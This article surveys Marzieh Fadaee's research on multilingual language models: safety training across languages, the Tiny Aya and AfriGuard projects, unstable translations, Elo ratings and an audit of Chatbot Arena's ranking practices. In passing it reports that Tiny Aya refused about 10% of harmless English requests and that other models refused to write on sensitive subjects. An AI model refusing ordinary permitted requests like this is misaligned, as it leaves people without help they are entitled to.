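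Fadaee and her colleagues had people write prompts in several languages to provoke harmful answers, and label each harm as global or local. They then compared ways of making a model safer, including direct preference optimization (DPO) and training on good answers, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The best methods made the model safer in all six languages with little loss of general ability. This is encouraging for cultural fit, but all six are among the world's most widely spoken languages, and the method depends on finding people who can recognise local harm.

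### Tiny Aya

The lab returned to broader coverage with Tiny Aya, released in February 2026, but made equality the main goal. The models have 3.35 billion parameters and cover 70 languages. Fadaee is the last author of the report and one of its three principal senior advisors, with Kreutzer and Ahmet Üstün.

Salamanca and colleagues began with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer trained mostly on large languages splits words from small languages into many fragments, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. They therefore gave extra weight to languages whose family and script had little data. They also balanced the languages in the 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

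For the instruction data, they translated requests into languages that lacked them and adapted some to local culture. Three much larger models then answered many of the requests, and one of them, Cohere's Command A, combined the best parts of their answers. The report concludes that multilingual ability does not have to grow with a model's size. That is true of the finished model, but its success still depended on scale because it learned from large models.

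The team trained one version on all regions and others on groups of related regions, then merged the parameters of each regional version with those of the global one. This produced Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The regional versions translate from English better than Tiny Aya Global. On ChrF, a measure similar to BLEU, they score an average of 5.5 points higher for South Asian languages but only 1.7 points higher for African languages.

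The table compares Tiny Aya Global with two models of similar size. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation, which is lower when a model performs more evenly across languages.

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests, 66 languages | 86.9 (6.2) | 77.6 (24.9) | 81.1 (18.3) |
| Translation, 55 languages | 46.0 (10.4) | 41.9 (13.2) | 40.1 (14.0) |
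| School maths, 35 languages | 52.8 (11.7) | 55.4 (26.5) | 62.5 (26.7) |
| School maths, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| General knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 (7.3) | 45.3 (6.6) | 54.8 (10.3) |

Of the three models, Tiny Aya performs most evenly across languages on the first three tests. In maths, this is partly because it does worse in the larger languages. It is far ahead in the African languages but behind overall, so it must be behind elsewhere. That trade probably suits speakers of Yoruba better than speakers of German. The test of open-ended requests also favours Tiny Aya because it uses only languages that Tiny Aya supports.

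In a safety test in ten languages, Tiny Aya Global gave safe responses at least 87% of the time in each language, while Qwen 3.5's lowest rate was 54%. Command A judged the responses, which may have favored Tiny Aya because it had partly learned what counts as safe from Command A. Tiny Aya also refused about 10% of harmless English requests, compared with about 3% for Qwen 3.5.

Cultural fit improved least. Salamanca and colleagues described social situations from 75 countries, in the local language, and asked models whether the behaviour was acceptable there. At least one version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 in 39 countries, which is a weak result because several versions were compared with a single rival. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes a community project that reached a similar conclusion, finding that models often relied on shallow cues when a prompt's language pointed to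 one culture and its content to another. In the World Summit AI interview, Fadaee said she judges progress by how "weird and unnatural" a model feels to a native speaker, which is much harder to score.

Tiny Aya is small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. Compressed to 2.14 gigabytes, it generates about 32 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. A compressed version generates about 10 per second on an iPhone 13, which is slow but usable.

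### AfriGuard

AfriGuard, which Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* page dates to 26 October 2026, tests safety in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Fadaee is not an author. Kreutzer is the last of the 23 authors and the only one from Cohere Labs, so the paper is a collaboration rather than the lab's own project.

Azime and colleagues used xAI's Grok 3 to generate situations set in particular African countries, with two safe and two unsafe requests for each. They chose Grok 3 partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. Native speakers checked whether the situations were realistic and labelled the requests, then reviewed and corrected machine translations of them. The dataset has nearly 2,000 requests per language. Because an American model first wrote the situations in English, the dataset may still miss harms that a local writer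 would have thought of.

The most useful finding is that models often failed to help with dangerous requests because their answers were garbled or incomplete, not because they had detected the danger. A test that only counts unhelpful answers would record these as successes, and the same model could become more dangerous as its Hausa or Wolof improved.

After the team trained Tiny Aya Earth on the new data, which paired requests with suitable answers or refusals, its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. The model's responses also shifted from garbled text towards proper refusals.

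## Testing whether models and rankings are reliable

A good score isn't reliable if a tiny change would overturn it. In Amsterdam, Fadaee studied how a model can translate a sentence well but garble it when one number in it changes. At Cohere, she studied how a ranking can put a different model first when the same votes are counted in a different order.

### Translations that change for no good reason

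Fadaee showed that translation models of the 2010s translated idioms poorly, using a test set she had built with colleagues. Fadaee and Monz (2020) found in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* that these models could also mistranslate ordinary sentences.

They took German and English sentences from six years of translation competitions and made about 10,000 variations with four kinds of edit:

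- deleting a common adverb, such as "now"
- raising a number by between one and five
- inserting a common word where it often appears in similar phrases
- changing a person's gender, such as "he" to "she"

Nearly all the edited sentences still made sense, and the rest of the translation should have stayed the same, but it often changed. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, correctly translated a German sentence as "I am relieved and very modest". When Fadaee and Monz removed the German word for "very", the translation became "I am easier and modest". Another sentence described an accident involving a coach with 43 elderly passengers. When they changed 43 to 45, the translation described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

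They counted how many word pieces differed between the two translations, and how far apart the first and last differences were. They called the change major if both figures were above 10. Major changes occurred in 13% of variations for the Transformer and 18% for a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time.

A major change can still be a harmless paraphrase, so annotators also compared the quality of the translations in a sample of 400. Quality changed in 26% of variations for the recurrent network and 19% for the Transformer. Because quality could rise or fall, these figures measure instability rather than errors. The sample is too small to show precisely how much more stable the Transformer was.

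BLEU scores didn't show any of this, because a normal test set contains only one version of each sentence. On the 2017 German-to-English test, the Transformer scored 32.1 and the recurrent network 28.2. Both models are long obsolete and the percentages don't apply to current translators, but the method still does, because anyone can edit a sentence slightly and see what else changes.

### Chess ratings for language models

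By 2023, many developers were ranking chatbots by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which was better. They often used Elo, the rating system from chess, to turn these votes into a ranking. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which lists Fadaee as the last of five authors, examined whether Elo suited language models.

Elo first predicts the result of a match between A and B from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

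E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

E_A is A's expected score, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After the match, A's rating changes:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose A and B both start at 1400 and K is 16. A wins the first match, which makes the ratings 1408 and 1392. B wins the second. Because A was the slight favourite, it loses a little more than it gained, and the ratings become 1399.6 and 1400.4. B is ahead because it won last, even though each has won once.

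That suits chess, where recent results matter more because players improve and decline. A language model stays the same throughout a test, so the order in which people vote doesn't reflect its quality.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models and shuffled their order. When one model won 60% of the time, the order hardly mattered. When the win rate was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a large K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 random orders made them more stable, and using more orders helped little.

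Shuffling cannot remove the luck in the votes themselves. A model that wins 51% of the time in the long run will still get fewer than half the votes in about a quarter of 1,000-vote tests.

Elo also gives each model a single number, which assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Leaderboards rely on this assumption to rank models that have never been compared directly. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A and C were never compared. With K at 1, the average over 100 match orders wrongly put B 20 points above A. With K at 16, A came out 7 points ahead. Ratings can therefore get the order wrong even when the votes don't contradict each other. The simulation does not show how often people's preferences are actually circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

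Real votes on 400 prompts gave similar results. Ratings were stable when the votes between two models split 64–36, but unstable when they split 51–49. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the votes, with a small K for closely matched models and a larger one where the gap is clear. They also warn against trusting rankings of similar models unless every pair has been compared directly.

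### The audit of Chatbot Arena

The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site calls each contest a battle. It started with Elo but switched in December 2023 to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, π:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

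If A's strength is 2 and B's is 1, A should win two-thirds of the time. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, using all the votes at once, so their order no longer matters. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like Elo's, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that the votes are a fair sample, and that a chain of battles connects every model to every other. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's practices broke these assumptions and favoured a few large companies. Fadaee and Hooker were the paper's joint senior authors.

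The Cohere researchers had a stake in the findings because the company's Command and Aya models compete on the leaderboard, which the paper discloses. The study began after the team noticed in late 2024 that Aya Expanse, one of the lab's open-weight models, was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary models. Some of the other authors work at universities, including Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

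The team combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the team also wrote a program that started 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. The team found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google and seven from Amazon. A company could see all its scores privately and publish only the best variant.

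These counts depend on models naming their makers correctly, and they cover only a few months. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published by NeurIPS in 2025, no longer names Meta; it attributes the 27 variants to "one provider".

Arena replied that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many variants as the site had room for. It said that large labs tested more because they built more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested a model privately before this study. Arena did promise to state explicitly in its policy that every company may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording had not made this clear.

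In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena itself said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

### How much it helps to pick the best variant

The sharpest disagreement is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

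Both figures follow from the same statistical result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. The gain is that number times the standard deviation, so it grows in proportion to the spread of the variants' scores.

| Assumed standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
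| 6.3 points (identical variants, 3,000 votes each) | +10 | +13 | +14 |
| 21 points (the same noise, plus real differences of 20) | +32 | +42 | +47 |
| 65 points (needed for a gain of 100 from 10 variants) | +100 | +130 | +146 |

In the top row, the variants are identical, so the top scorer is just the luckiest. Its gain is close to Arena's estimate and disappears as new people vote. In the middle row, the variants differ in how well they win votes. About nine-tenths of the gain in this row would remain however many people voted, because the chosen variant is usually better than the average one.

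An appendix in a revised version of the paper addresses this distinction, arguing that the advantage doesn't vanish because companies test variants that differ. That is a good answer to Arena's claim that it does vanish, but it doesn't support the 100-point figure. The appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, while the main text still gives 100 from 10.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. Two identical copies of an Aya model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, around 20 points or more on each score, overlapped. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. This suggests that real differences between versions can affect scores, but one pair is too few to estimate how much scores vary from version to version.

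Arena sees real gains from testing as a benefit, since testing helps companies find their best models. That is a fair view for someone choosing between published models, because the winner does get more votes. But the ranking is a less fair comparison of companies if one picked its model from 27 variants and another submitted the only model it had.

### Unequal data and disappearing models

Companies also receive real users' prompts from battles and can use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences 8.9%.

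Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8%, when the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% excluded open-weight models such as Llama. Including them raises the paper's figure to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

They disagree more about the cause. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of the battles the team sampled, while no model from Allen AI, a non-profit lab, reached 4%. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because users preferred that.

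To measure how much Arena data helps a model, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

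Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not the Arena, so the paper had not shown that training on the data would more than double a model's success with human voters. ArenaHard ranks models much as the Arena does, with a reported correlation of 98.6%, but a gain from this kind of training might not carry over in full. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the model learned only to please Arena users, because practice at answering chat prompts would probably not improve factual knowledge.

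By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. They included 80% of the proprietary models, 88% of the open-weight models and 89% of the open-source ones.

Removals can distort a ranking because the prompts keep changing. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired model never answers the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the tasks changed, altered the order of the others. This shows that the problem is possible but doesn't establish that it affected the real ranking. Arena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

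### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Companies get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Companies may test several, as far as capacity allows |
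| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena decides which models to retire |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly addressed. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Adopted |

The public list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two other changes. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to battles that are rare in its data, to offset differences in how often models appear. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. The label addresses lucky scores, but not the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ.

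Arena has also tightened its rules on scoring unreleased models. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required companies that wanted an early score to confirm in writing that the public model would be identical to the one tested.

In 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from 1 July. In its October 2026 rules, it promises to share only "portions" of its data, which makes it harder to independently check the full ranking.

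Small changes in procedure can still bias the votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles. It then found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases in its Bradley-Terry calculation before counting these votes in May.

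### What an average hides

Even a perfectly stable ranking can hide a model's worst failures. In her 2026 interview with World Summit AI, Fadaee said that averaging makes models easier to compare, but "what you lose is the long tail of performance", meaning the many languages in which a model does badly. These invented scores show how:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 80 |
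| Spanish | 92 | 79 |
| Hindi | 86 | 76 |
| Swahili | 70 | 70 |
| Wolof | 33 | 65 |
| **Average** | **75** | **74** |

Model A ranks first, although it is almost useless in Wolof. If the test covered only English, Spanish and Hindi, A would lead by 91 to 78 and the results would not show its failure in Wolof.

An average also affects what developers work on. Five more points in English raise the average as much as five more in Wolof, and English is usually easier to improve. Fadaee said that chasing a single score would have pushed her team to favour the languages that tests reward most, so it reported Tiny Aya's results language by language. Reporting this way also suits Tiny Aya, whose main strength is that it performs evenly across languages. Even printing just the lowest score next to the average would reveal Model A's weakness.

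Fadaee recommends that a small team working on one neglected language build a test before training anything. The test can be small, but it should cover the tasks users need, and native speakers should check it. She also warns against trusting it for too long, because a team that treats its first test as a fixed goal may stop asking what it is trying to build.
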